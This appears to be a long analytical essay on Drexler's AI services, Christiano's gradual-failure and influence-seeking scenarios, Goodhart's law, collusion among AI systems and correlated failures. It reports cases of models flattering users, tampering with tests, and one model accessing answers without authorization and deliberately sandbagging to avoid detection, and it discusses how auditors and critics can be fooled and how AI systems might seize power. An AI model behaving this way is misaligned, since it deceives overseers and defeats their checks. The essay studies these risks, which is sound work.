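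In this story an economy of ems turns into an economy of services, which is a loss because the ems were people. Drexler's economy starts with services that work for human clients, so somebody benefits as long as the clients survive and can pay. This avoids one of Bostrom's problems, but the outcome still depends on who owns the services. Caplan noticed a related gap in Hanson's book, complaining in a shorter assessment, also on Econlib (2016), that it tacitly treats ems as fully human and gives perhaps 2% of its space to the lives of biological humans. He thought an author with no view on whether ems have minds would have given biological humans about half.

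### Other AI has come first

Hanson's scenario depends on ems arriving before other software can do most jobs. Readers doubted this from the start. One commenter on Econlib (2016) asked whether anyone would use an em of the world's best taxi driver to run autonomous cars. Another, on Overcoming Bias, expected the software that already surrounds us to stay ahead of something that "doesn't remotely exist".

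Those who expected AI to arrive before brain emulations have been right so far. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and a wiring diagram is still far from a working emulation. Meanwhile, AI companies sell general models that complete programming jobs lasting a day or more. Hanson told Voices in AI that ordinary AI would need centuries at its past rate of progress, which would have left plenty of time to develop emulations.

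Hanson still presents the scenario from *The Age of EM*, including in a 2026 talk (Hanson, 2026). His insurance post is more cautious about AI in general than the interview. In the post, he finds it plausible that machines will someday displace nearly everyone from their jobs, and "not crazy" to think this could happen suddenly. But he is fairly sure that most investors consider the risk remote, which is partly why he thinks the insurance would be cheap.

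The wage argument relies on cheap copying, so it would work as well for a trained model as for a brain emulation. AI has not yet caused mass unemployment. On Labor Day 2026 the economics blog Noahpinion described human labor as "alive and well in the age of AI", and in August the economist Steve Hanke argued, as reported in TechSpot's *Economist Steve Hanke says AI won't destroy most jobs* (2026), that AI costs more than hiring humans. The wage argument doesn't apply where AI costs more, but that may change soon. If costs keep falling 13-fold a year, as Epoch estimated for a fixed benchmark score, AI that costs ten times as much as a human for a job today will match the human's price in about eleven months.

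Forecasts of wages vary widely. An Epoch AI article puts the chance that human wages fall below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within a century, mainly because land and energy will eventually limit growth. It adds that people could still live well on other income. In a model by Konrad Kording and Ioana Marinescu, described by the podcast Justified Posteriors, wages start to fall once AI does roughly a third of intelligence tasks.

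Hanson's prediction that a few templates would supply most workers also fits today's AI quite well, with a handful of foundation models in place of a few hundred people. His account of eviction fits too, because a better model can replace millions of copies of an older one within weeks. But nobody has to pay those copies, and they have savings to protect only if someone gives them some.

Ems' character is the feature of an em economy that applies least to AI services. An em of an honest accountant would keep her honesty and her understanding of what the books are for. A billing service's behavior depends on what its training rewarded, and therefore on what its developers could measure.

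## How bounded services can pursue the wrong measures

A hospital can count its unpaid bills every night, but it may need years to learn whether its patients are healthier. In the first part of *What failure looks like*, Christiano argues that this difference in how easily things can be measured could gradually cause people to lose control of their society, even if no AI system seeks power.

### Christiano's argument in steps

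Christiano begins with a voter. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep whichever works. Trial and error is much less help to someone who wants Bob to work out whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants, because no quick result shows whether the help succeeded. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Some goals are easy to measure over short periods and others are hard. Reported crimes are easy to count, for example, but prevented crimes are not.
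2. Trial and error works well for measurable goals. For other goals, people also need to understand why an action would turn out well.
3. Machine learning widens the gap, because it can try an enormous number of strategies and keep those that score best.
4. People notice when a measure goes wrong, and they correct it. As society becomes more complex, they need machine learning to make the corrections too, and they judge the corrections by other measures.
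5. Human reasoning about the future becomes weaker compared with the systems that pursue measures, and eventually it stops steering.

Christiano's first example is profit, which roughly tracks what companies do for consumers today. He expects companies to eventually raise profits mostly through consumer manipulation, regulatory capture, extortion and theft. He also expects police forces to reduce complaints and make people report feeling safer, eventually by hiding their own failures and intimidating people who complain. In his scenario, legislation will seem to solve problems because it has made them harder to see, and even rich investors who try to use their profits to change the world will have advisers who manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded.

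Most of the argument depends on the fourth step, since societies have always used flawed measures and have often replaced the worst of them. One reader asked why AI should make this harder when a generally intelligent system could also pursue hard-to-measure goals. Christiano agreed that AI need not favor measurable goals, but he was describing the methods developers actually use, which involve trying many things and doing more of what works.

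Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, lists five reasons why a society might fail to correct its course:

- Anyone who gives up the measures falls behind competitors.
- People who profit from the systems lobby to keep them.
- The evidence is ambiguous, because all the clear numbers are improving.
- People lose the skills they would need to take over again.
- The AI systems themselves resist changes that would lower their scores.

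Rohin Shah, commenting on Clarke's post, thought that lost skills and resistance from the systems were the main reasons to expect such a world to last.

### A hospital that meets its targets

Christiano did not apply his argument to Drexler's services, but doing so leads to the criticism that every service can be bounded, obedient and safe by itself while the whole set optimizes the wrong things. Drexler's bounds limit a service's task, resources and time, but they don't make its score a good measure of what people want.

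Suppose the hospital board wants a healthier city. Each month it can measure the average wait for surgery, the cost of drugs per patient, and how satisfied patients are when they go home. It gives each number to a different service:

- The rostering service shortens the average wait by favoring quick operations, and it asks patients with complicated conditions for a second referral before they can join the list.
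- The purchasing service switches to a cheaper drug that requires more follow-up visits, which come out of another budget.
- The discharge service learns that patients give higher ratings when it makes their recovery sound easy.

Every service finishes on time, stays within its budget, and does what the board asked. All three measures improve. Meanwhile, the sickest patients wait longer without appearing on any list, and some patients go home without understanding how to care for themselves.

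A director who hears about such a patient might persuade the board to hire another service to improve the targets. The board then has to judge the new service's work. If it does so by next quarter's complaints and satisfaction ratings, it has reached Christiano's fourth step.

Clarke gives a similar example for "CAIS-type scenarios". A police service with bounded resources must minimize complaints before the end of the day. It has no reason to run a long advertising campaign to convince people that complaining is useless, because the results would come too late to count. But it might offer better protection to people who don't complain. Clarke concludes that our prospects are better with bounded services than with more general AI, which seems right for each day's work. But if the police department also trains next month's version on this month's results, small tricks that worked can become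 standard practice.

### Choosing the best of many options

A flawed measure can still be useful. Suppose the rostering service generates many possible rosters and uses the one with the highest score. Each roster's score is its true value V plus an error X. V and X are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

The score then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54, so the highest-scoring of ten rosters has an expected score of 1.54 × 1.41 = 2.18. Since V and X vary equally, each contributes half of that score on average, and the roster's expected true value is 1.09.

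| Rosters tried | Expected score of the winner | Its expected true value | Expected value if the board could choose by true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

Searching a hundred times as many rosters more than doubles the true value, so the patients are better off, even though the score now overstates that value by 2.29 instead of 1.09. On these assumptions the hospital should keep searching.

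*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this holds for any independent error whose distribution has sufficiently *light tails*, meaning that errors become rare very quickly as they get larger. If the true value has no upper limit, its average keeps rising as the required score rises. So pursuing a score hard won't necessarily end badly just because the score is imperfect.

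### When a higher score means a worse result

Now suppose that each roster has a one-in-a-thousand chance of triggering a recording fault that adds 20 points to its score. A search of ten rosters has a 1% chance of including a faulty one, and the winner's expected true value is 1.08. In a search of a thousand, the chance is 63%, and a faulty roster will win almost regardless of how bad it is. The winner's expected true value is then 0.97, so searching a hundred times as many rosters makes the patients slightly worse off.

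A much larger search would find many faulty rosters and could choose a good one among them. This doesn't help if the errors have *heavy tails*, because there is always a bigger error to find. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error's tail is heavy enough compared with that of the true value, very strong selection produces options that are, on average, no better than one chosen at random. They named the effect after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

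A common safeguard is to penalize an AI model during training for straying far from its earlier behavior. If the errors in its score are heavy-tailed, the model can get around this penalty by very rarely doing something with an extremely inflated score. Its average score can then rise arbitrarily high while its behavior hardly changes.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) estimates how selective people can safely be when errors follow a power law, a common kind of heavy-tailed distribution. Even if a measure has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, choosing only from a group smaller than the top 49% of options can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99 the limit is 14%, and choosing safely from the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. These limits don't apply to the normally distributed errors in the first example, where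 the highest-scoring of a thousand options is a good choice.

The errors so far have been unrelated to how good a roster is. Manipulation is worse because it raises the score by doing harm. Suppose the faulty rosters gain their 20 points by keeping sick patients off the list, and that this lowers their true value by 3 on average. The highest-scoring of ten rosters still has an expected value of 1.05, but the highest-scoring of a thousand has one of −0.93, which is worse than picking a roster at random.

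*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) proves a more extreme result for a case in which large errors are more likely when the true value is low. As the required score m rises, the expected true value falls toward its minimum in proportion to 1/m^(b−1), where b measures how quickly large errors become rare. If b is 3, doubling the required score cuts the expected value to a quarter. In this example, lighter tails (a larger b) make the value fall faster. The tails therefore matter less than they first seem to, and judging a measure also requires knowing how its errors arise.

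Kwa and colleagues examined two *reward models*, which are programs that score a language model's answers during training. When the larger one scored 16,000 texts written by a language model, its scores looked approximately normal, which suggests that its errors are light-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are rare. But they also write that errors and true value probably aren't independent in practice. Services that deal with people give a clear reason to doubt independence, because a service that hides a problem improves its score and makes the problem harder to fix.

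### What the scores leave out

Scores can contain errors, and most also leave out things people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) proves that if a score covers only some of what people want, and optimization settles on a final state, then everything the score omits ends up at its minimum. The result depends on every improvement using up something scarce. Real hospitals are less constrained, since a cleaner operating room can both shorten stays and reduce infections. People can also avoid the worst outcome by repeatedly changing what the score covers, although Christiano's fourth step gives a reason to doubt that they will always know what to change.

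*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) models a milder case, in which an AI system gives some weight to what its principal wants. If a measured quality has importance w to the principal and weight r in the evaluation, the system gives it the weight λr + (1−λ)w, where λ is how closely the system's behavior follows the evaluation. An unmeasured quality gets only (1−λ)w, so the system always tends to put too little effort into it.

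The model always produces this tendency, but it doesn't determine how large the effect is. Suppose the discharge service divides its effort between pleasing patients, which counts toward its score, and explaining their treatment, which doesn't. The board values both equally, so w = 1 for both, while r = 1 for pleasing patients and r = 0 for explaining. If λ is one half and the quality of each grows with the square root of effort, the service puts 80% of its effort into pleasing patients. Its explanations are 37% worse than under an even split, which would be best for the board, but the total value to the board is only 5% lower. If the service follows the score entirely, it explains nothing and the total value is 29% lower.

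Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows as AI systems get more tools, because tools can go wrong in combination. The same reasoning applies to services that pass work to one another. Forty services have 780 possible pairs, so even if only one pair in ten matters, the hospital has 78 handovers to check besides the forty jobs. Each service could pass its own test while patients get lost in the handovers. If the budget for checking grows more slowly than the number of pairs that matter, the share of jobs and handovers the hospital checks falls toward zero. That assumption may be too pessimistic, since AI could also make checks cheaper.

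A score can also go wrong by rewarding something that is useful only as a step toward a goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that even a small reward of this kind can be enough. Suppose the purchasing service gets 20 points when a patient receives a scarce drug that takes 30 days to replace. To encourage it to prepare, the board adds one point for each day the drug is in stock. The service then never gives anyone the drug, because keeping it in stock for those 30 days earns 30 points, while treating a patient earns only 20.

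### Drexler's safeguards

Drexler had proposed several remedies before Christiano's post appeared. In chapter 22, he suggests training AI to predict what people would approve of. The training material would include news, fiction, advice columns, court records and moral philosophy, and volunteers could invent difficult cases to fool the system. Such a system could warn that people would object to hiding sick patients, even if the board had never thought to forbid it. When it predicted concern but could not tell whether people would approve, it could ask them.

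Drexler thinks the criteria for human approval may be fairly simple for a self-driving car but intractable for tasks that broadly affect human affairs. He also notes that a model of human approval can only be applied to consequences that someone has predicted. If nobody foresees that a cheap drug will bring patients back to the hospital, the purchasing plan will still seem acceptable.

Christiano expected developers to build something like this. In a comment, he wrote that they could probably prevent AI from killing people by having it choose actions that lead to videos people would rate as acceptable. He thought the videos would still look fine when things had gone wrong in ways too complicated for people to understand. Predicted approval is a better proxy than waiting times because it covers much more of what people want, but it will still miss harms that people can't recognize.

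Drexler's second remedy is to have other AI systems look for perverse plans and monitor how services behave. An auditing service could earn its reward by finding patients whom the rostering service had missed. It would need evidence that the rostering service doesn't control, such as phone calls to people who had seen a doctor but never had an operation, because if it read only the official waiting list, it would probably find nothing wrong.

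Chapter 25 deals with manipulative advice. An adviser scored on results has a reason to exaggerate, because advice achieves nothing unless the client follows it. Suppose a plan would be worth 10 to a hospital, whose board has a 50% chance of adopting it after an honest description and a 90% chance after an exaggerated one. Exaggeration raises the adviser's expected score from 5 to 9. Drexler would instead score the adviser on how well the plan would work if the board adopted it. The adviser would then score 10 either way and gain nothing by exaggerating.

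This is a neat solution for a client who can choose how to train the adviser. It doesn't help if the estimate of 10 comes from a bad measure. It also doesn't protect clients from their own preferences, as Drexler admits at the end of the chapter. If developers compete for customers, he writes, they may favor systems that produce "perversely appealing messages", much as news outlets that compete for attention often publish false stories. He also expects people seeking profit and power to use AI to deceive on a much larger scale. This concession brings him close to Christiano's case about profit, because markets use demand as the measure for choosing among services.

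### Models that please users or game their tests

In April 2025, for example, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, after adding a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI later said that the new version had done well on the usual tests and that users in a trial seemed to like it, but that some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off. The company relied on the favorable results and released the update. The model flattered people and endorsed bad ideas so eagerly that OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. The company concluded that the new reward had weakened another one that had been limiting flattery.

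The testers had noticed something that OpenAI did not yet measure, which fits Christiano's argument well. The quick withdrawal counts against it, though the flattery in this case was obvious. In Wang and Huang's model, more ordinary flattery arises when raters have trouble telling uncomfortable truths from pleasing errors, because the score then gives too much weight to pleasing the raters.

Customers may not reject services that do this. In 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did, even when the users described deceiving or harming someone. In experiments, people who discussed a quarrel with a flattering model became more certain they were right and less willing to make peace. Yet they rated its answers more highly and were more willing to use it again, which is evidence for the kind of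 competition Drexler feared.

Other models have gamed tests of their work. METR reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 tried to cheat in about 30% of its runs on one set of AI research tasks. In one case, o3 was asked to make a program faster and instead tampered with the way the test measured time. On a larger and more varied set of software tasks, the rate was below 1%. METR suggested that the rates might differ because o3 could see exactly how the research tasks were scored. *ImpossibleBench*, also from 2025, reported similar behavior in models given programming tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions. On one version, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed about three quarters of the tests, which it could do only by ignoring the instructions. Hiding the tests from models removed nearly all the cheating.

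This suggests that the hospital should keep services away from the records that determine their scores. Even then, a service can learn which behavior gets good ratings without seeing the scoring formula. Newer models still pursue high scores, as the repeated runs in Epoch's 2026 test of AI research showed.

### Whether AI could repair the measures

Some readers of Christiano's post expected AI to help people notice bad measures. One commenter thought Christiano's story assumed that human reasoning would stay about as powerful as it is now, when AI could improve it. The hospital's board could have an AI system explain an unfamiliar drug, follow a group of patients for a year, or point out which successes depend on the definition of a waiting list.

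Carl Shulman thought that the world Christiano described in his first part would not last long. In his view, people with fairly well aligned AI would immediately use it to make better aligned AI and to undo problems like manipulation by social networks that maximize clicks. If they had lost the power to do this, they would soon lose nearly all control. Christiano was fairly hopeful, and his median expectation was that people would solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe.

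Shulman's repair could fail because partly aligned systems may pursue the wrong goal in this task too. Repair is most likely to work where people can check a solution more easily than they can find one. If an auditing service reports that 200 patients have disappeared from the waiting list, the board can call those patients to check. It can't check as easily whether new targets will make the city healthier in twenty years, which is the kind of question on which Christiano expects human judgment to fall behind.

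The researcher Ben Garfinkel objected that since the Industrial Revolution, institutions have used more and more proxies and pursued them harder, yet life has generally improved. This is good evidence that heavy use of proxies doesn't have to end in disaster, and it is what we would expect from the example with normal errors. It is weaker evidence about much stronger optimization, because a measure can work well when choosing among ten options but fail when choosing among a thousand.

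Such cases are hard to judge, as Clarke's example of CompStat shows. American police departments use this system to track crime and police activity. In New York, crime figures helped to determine officers' pay and promotion, and officers responded by leaving some crimes unrecorded. One year's figures showed an 80% fall in crime, while officers said in interviews that the true fall was about 40%. Despite this fall, Clarke finds it plausible that the pressure to meet targets made cities less safe than they would otherwise have been, since police forces had introduced other successful reforms at the same time.

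People learned of the gap because officers could tell an interviewer what they had left out of the records. Clarke worried that machine learning systems would be harder to question. Shah replied that people can inspect an AI system's workings more easily than a human brain, so replacing individual workers with AI might not make an institution harder to understand. Another commenter answered that a newspaper editor can explain why a story is on the front page, but it is much harder to learn why Facebook's algorithm showed someone a particular post. In the hospital, nurses and clerks who know which patients the list leaves out could reveal the gap as the New York officers did, but the hospital may no longer employ them once services do their work.

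## Influence-seeking, collusion and correlated failure among many systems

A hospital board that has let its nurses and clerks go would have to rely on other AI systems to find out what its waiting list leaves out. The second part of *What failure looks like* considers what happens if some of those systems behave well only because it benefits them. Christiano calls these systems influence-seeking. Whatever their final goals, they tend to expand their own power or resources, much as corrupt bureaucrats and growth-obsessed companies do.

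### How training could select for influence

Training tries out a huge number of *policies*, or ways of choosing what to do, and keeps those that score well. Suppose some of them model the world well enough to make plans. A policy whose goals match its developers' goals will score well. So will one that seeks influence, because developers give more work and trust to systems with good scores. Developers therefore can't use the scores to distinguish between these two kinds of policy.

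Christiano did not know how often training would produce an influence-seeker. Many different final goals would lead a system to seek influence, and few goals match what its developers intended, so influence-seeking policies may be more common than policies that pursue the intended goal. But training changes policies gradually, and a system might learn to do roughly the right thing while it is still too simple to gain anything by scheming. If it later becomes sophisticated but still understands its goal imperfectly, a little more influence-seeking could raise its score as much as a slightly better understanding would. Christiano found it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default. He thought it possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

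One commenter objected to Christiano's argument with the example of an AI system trained on a boat-racing game, which learned to collect power-ups and never finish the race. If its goal had been to collect power-ups forever, it should have finished the race properly so that its developers would leave the game running. It probably didn't because its model of the world did not include the developers. Christiano's argument therefore applies only to systems whose model of the world includes somebody judging them, which covers any service built on a modern language model but not the boat-racing system.

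Tests can make influence-seekers harder to find. If the hospital gives more responsibility to services that seem honest, seeming honest becomes the best way to gain responsibility. Christiano compares efforts to suppress influence-seeking to an immune system, which works only while it has information that the influence-seeker lacks. Once AI systems are more sophisticated than people, the immune system must also consist of AI, and training that AI can produce influence-seekers in the same way.

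### More openings in a distributed world

Christiano says the same concern arises without a single powerful machine, even if the reasoning is spread over a whole economy and the trial and error consists of engineers adjusting an automated company. Two of his other remarks bear on Drexler's services. He says that avoiding end-to-end training may help prevent influence-seeking, because people can better understand, and so control, the reasoning that develops. But once influence-seekers exist, he says, "a messy distributed world just creates more and more opportunities" for them.

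At the hospital, separate services have to send one another messages that people can read, so a director can see the purchasing service's monthly requests for a larger budget. A single network trained to go from raw records to final decisions might never produce anything like a request. But Drexler's model doesn't guarantee this advantage, since he argues in one chapter that end-to-end training is compatible with services.

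The hospital's several dozen services also have accounts, permissions and contracts with several suppliers. An influence-seeking purchasing service could favor a supplier that gives it wider access, or make itself the only system that has a record of where the spare anesthetics are. Each step would look like ordinary business to whoever approved it. Dividing the work among services therefore helps most before any of them starts seeking influence, and afterward it helps only if someone compares what the different services gain.

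### Drexler's conditions for collusion

Drexler proposes having AI systems check one another. In chapter 20, "Collusion among superintelligent oracles can readily be avoided", he discusses *oracles*, systems that only answer questions. He would like to use them on AI safety problems even though no single oracle is trustworthy. He argues that successful collusion depends on conditions that designers control, in reply to the usual objection that the systems doing the checking would join in the deception. The last column of this table shows how his conditions apply to services that all run on one foundation model.

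| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when | Services on one foundation model |
|---|---|---|
| Few systems have to take part | Many have to take part | There are many copies, but they may all decide alike |
| It succeeds even if some refuse | One refusal ruins it | One refusal may still ruin it, but a copy is less likely to refuse alone |
| Systems have similar histories and aims | Their histories differ or their aims conflict | Their roles can conflict, but their training is the same |
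| They decide repeatedly and see what the others do | Each decides once and sees little | This depends on their memory and on which records they share |
| They all know that these conditions hold | They lack such common knowledge | Each copy can guess a good deal about the others from what it knows of itself |

Drexler argues that good engineering favors the middle column anyway. Developers get better answers if several different systems compete to propose them and several different critics look for mistakes. A frozen system can work on each problem without any memory of earlier ones, and it needs only the information relevant to its task. In his later essays, Drexler sums this up as adversarial roles, diverse training and constrained communication. He also quotes Christiano's 2015 statement that the argument for robust collusion rests on many unstated assumptions.

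Several critics give less protection when they share a model. Suppose a dishonest plan has to get past five critics, each with a 50% chance of exposing it. The plan gets past all five about 3% of the time if they judge independently, but 50% of the time if they are copies that respond identically. A hundred more copies would not help, while adding one independent critic from another developer would cut the figure to 25%. Copies with different instructions and different evidence would fall in between, so giving the auditing service its own records is useful even if it has to use the same model.

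In a footnote, Drexler considers the worst case, in which superintelligent systems infer that others like them must exist and all decide to collude without communicating. He answers that such systems would also infer that there are others unlike them, including specialized critics with opposing roles, and would see that deception was risky. This is a good answer if such critics exist. But if a hospital rents all its systems, including the auditor, from one company, those systems would infer that the critics are copies too.

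### When the same systems meet every day

Oracles that answer one question and forget it have little chance to learn to cooperate with each other, but most of the hospital's services don't work that way. For example, two drug suppliers might use pricing services that can each keep prices high or undercut the other. The payoffs are the same as in the earlier data-sharing game. Each supplier gets 3 if both keep prices high and 1 if both undercut. If only one undercuts, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

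If they set prices only once, both services undercut. Now suppose that after each round there is a probability δ of another, and that each service keeps its price high until the other undercuts, after which it undercuts forever. Keeping prices high is then worth 3/(1−δ) in expectation, while undercutting is worth 5 now and 1 in each later round, or 5 + δ/(1−δ). High prices last if

3/(1−δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1−δ)

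which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2. Services that set prices every morning easily meet this condition. A service that could not see yesterday's prices could not punish the other for undercutting, so the arrangement would collapse, as Drexler's argument implies.

Economists have seen something like this in simulated markets, where simple learning programs told only to maximize profit often learned to charge more than competitive prices without sending one another messages. Language models have behaved similarly in some experiments. Most of these markets had a few sellers who could watch one another's prices, so the results fit Drexler's conditions well but don't show how common such collusion is in real markets. The results also show that systems can collude without scheming against their owners. In the hospital example, both suppliers would profit from their pricing services' collusion, and the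 hospital would pay more.

### Whether influence-seekers would want a catastrophe

Christiano expects influence-seeking systems to spend a long time being useful and looking harmless. In his scenario, one occasionally fails badly, as when an automated company takes its customers' money and disappears, or a police system starts seizing resources to avoid being shut down. People fix these small failures, and if they do it well, they may never see a medium-sized one that would persuade them to take stronger precautions.

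Eventually society depends on AI so heavily that it could not recover if many systems failed together. Influence-seekers may then expect to gain more from the aftermath of a catastrophe than from continuing to cooperate. Christiano thinks a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack would be the likely trigger. A few systems fail, and the disruption puts others in situations unlike any in their training. Frightened people make things worse. Unlike in an ordinary disaster, the influence-seekers remain afterward, and people probably can't get rid of them. He also describes a quieter version in which military leaders give an order one day and find it ignored.

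Richard Ngo doubted that influence-seekers would behave this way. He argued that the most influential systems would have the most to lose, so they should police one another and make catastrophes less likely. He compared the scenario to every world leader launching a coup at once. The world might never recover, but this is very unlikely unless the leaders have a strong way to coordinate and make binding commitments.

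Wei Dai replied that a catastrophe might be a faster or surer route to power, particularly if the systems expected humans to take back what they had lost. Strong coordination might not be necessary. During China's Warlord Era in the early twentieth century, many military commanders became warlords, which Wei Dai called a correlated "military commander failure". On this view, today's leaders refrain from coups mainly because a coup would let them do little that they can't do already.

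Ngo answered that the outcome depends on whether the systems that could cause a catastrophe and benefit from it can coordinate while others oppose them. He thought coordination would be difficult if each had about as much power as a company has now, and fairly easy if each had as much as a country. He expected the threshold would probably be crossed if alignment remained unsolved, but was quite unsure, since it depends on things like whether attack is easier than defense and how many powerful systems are mostly aligned. Wei Dai pointed out that influence-seekers might also leave humans alone because they expected to end up with almost everything anyway, which would be nearly as bad.

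The warlord comparison is a good reply to the claim that a simultaneous grab for power requires a pact, because each commander can see when central authority has collapsed. But the warlords already had soldiers and territory. An automated army would have comparable resources, while a service that can only schedule Saturday shifts would not. Drexler's limits on each service's resources therefore do more to reduce this danger than limits on communication do. AI systems could also seize power in some countries but not others. Shulman imagined a world in which they had taken over the United States and China while Japan's robot army remained under human control.

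### Failures with a common cause

Many services can also fail together without colluding or seeking influence. Suppose the hospital has ten essential services and each fails in 1% of years. If the failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail in the same year is 0.01^10, or 10^−20. Now suppose all ten run on one model with a hidden fault that has a 0.1% chance each year of disabling every copy. The probability that all ten fail in the same year rises to about 0.1%, or 10^17 times as high.

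The board would have trouble noticing the difference, because each service's failure rate rises only from 1% to about 1.1%, and the chance that at least one service fails in a given year rises only from 9.56% to 9.65%. After fifty years, there would still be a 95% chance that the shared fault had never appeared, and the hospital could have an excellent safety record. This is a statistical reason, in addition to Christiano's, why a medium-sized warning might never come.

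If five of the services moved to a second model with its own independent fault, the chance of both faults striking in the same year would be one in a million. But the two models may also share something else, such as a data center or a source of training data. If that has a 0.01% chance of bringing both down, it accounts for nearly all of the risk of losing both. Most customers rely on a handful of models, so a second supplier helps only to the extent that it is independent of the first.

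Failures can also spread from one service to the next. Suppose again that the ten services have no common fault and there is roughly a 10% chance of a first failure each year, but each failure has a 50% chance of causing another. All ten then fail in about 0.02% of years. If an epidemic leaves the staff no time to catch mistakes and that 50% chance rises to 80%, all ten fail in 1.3% of years, almost seventy times as often. This is why Christiano locates the danger in periods when society is already under strain.

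A shared disposition can make many systems fail together, just as a shared fault can. If a model is inclined to seize resources whenever it judges that it can get away with it, copies facing the same crisis may reach the same judgment at the same time. Drexler's limits on communication would not stop them, because they would not need to communicate. The disposition that training gives a model therefore matters a great deal when many services share that model.

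### What training did to o3

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for one such disposition in OpenAI's o3. They used versions saved at different stages of reinforcement learning for capabilities, with no safety training. They asked whether the model did what its developers wanted or what its *grader*, the automated process that scores its work, would reward. The two usually coincide, so behavior alone can't settle the question.

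The researchers therefore trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. They used training rather than instructions because a capable model might disbelieve instructions or recognize a test. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task. In the early version, the copy taught that the grader rewards finishing the task broke the promise 40% of the time, against 24% for the other copy. In the late version, the figures were 87% and 9%.

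The late version had already broken the promise at about the higher rate before it saw any documents. So the documents mostly made it honest, by convincing it that honesty would score well. Across 14 coding tests, the model also sided with the grader more often as training went on, though the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. Its choices changed comparatively little when the documents set two other authorities against each other.

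Reading a model's written reasoning would not catch all of this. On tests aimed at the behavior, two versions of o3 mentioned graders in 30–32% of transcripts but acted to please them in 39–42%. Højmark and colleagues also recount an incident from Anthropic's documentation of Claude Mythos, in which a model accessed the correct answers without authorization and then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This is very close to Christiano's fear about tests for seeming nice.

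The study makes the first half of Christiano's argument more plausible, because training favored a pattern that scores well for the wrong reason. It also complicates Drexler's point that rewards play no part once a system is in use. A model that is no longer being scored can still act on its beliefs about what would score well.

A model can want good scores without wanting influence. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives a reason to expect models to want it for its own sake. A schemer has to keep in mind that it pursues good scores only to serve a long-term goal. If training never uses this extra step, the step may disappear and leave a system that just wants good scores. Such a system would be less likely to wait years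 for its chance, but all its copies might still change their behavior together if they came to believe that nobody was grading them.

The effect may not be general either. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, but did not find it. One person's course project is modest evidence, but it suggests that the result for o3 depends on something more specific than the use of reinforcement learning.

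### Whether narrow training would be safer

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model gets 1,000 rounds of training. If they all come from one game, training can reinforce a trick specific to that game up to 1,000 times. If they are split evenly among a hundred games, each game's own trick can be reinforced at most ten times, but a habit of working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced in all 1,000 rounds. *Physics of RL* studies this competition in a toy model, where enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate by the end of training, however rare it is at the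 start. Each tenfold drop in its starting frequency requires multiplying the variety by about the same factor.

This is to some extent an argument for Drexler's bounded services. The hypothesis concerns the variety of tasks that earn rewards, and his translator could read a whole library and still be rewarded only for translation.

However, narrow training can teach shortcuts that work only in one place. Højmark and colleagues mention a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognize which hospital had taken an X-ray instead of looking for signs of the disease. Narrow training can also affect behavior outside the task. OpenAI notes in a post on its alignment blog that models trained to write insecure code or to cheat in realistic scenarios can start to behave badly in unrelated settings. OpenAI has found that good behavior can spread too, since training for beneficial traits in areas such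 as health reduced deception and reward hacking elsewhere.

Developers build most AI services today by taking a model that has already been rewarded for a wide range of tasks and then training it for a narrow one. Assigning that model to a narrow job such as billing may limit what it does without changing the goals it learned earlier. Adding more kinds of training tasks doesn't reliably fix this, because a competent model that pursues reward can score as well on them as a model that shares its developers' goals.

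Narrow training would probably help the hospital most if it were used for the auditor. An auditing model that shared none of the other services' training would be much closer to the diverse critic that Drexler's argument requires, and it would not need to be good at scheduling or billing. But if it understood those jobs too poorly, the other services could fool it, and it would lose the advantage in knowledge that Christiano's immune system depends on.

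## Whether smarter agents cost their principals more

An auditor that understands less than the services it checks is in much the same position as a patient listening to a surgeon. Economists call this the *principal-agent problem*, because the principal can't see everything the agent knows or does. Hanson thinks economists' findings on this problem count heavily against Christiano's scenario.

### Hanson's argument

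Hanson had told Yudkowsky that a sudden takeover did not fit the research on economic growth. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* he tells Christiano that his fear does not fit the research on agency. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Christiano's story is an agency problem. People delegate work to AI systems that know more than they do, and the systems serve them badly.
2. Economists have studied such problems at length. Hanson notes that Google Scholar lists 234,000 papers with the keyword "principal-agent".
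3. Their models typically assume perfectly rational agents, who reason correctly in every situation, and the principals' losses usually still turn out to be modest.
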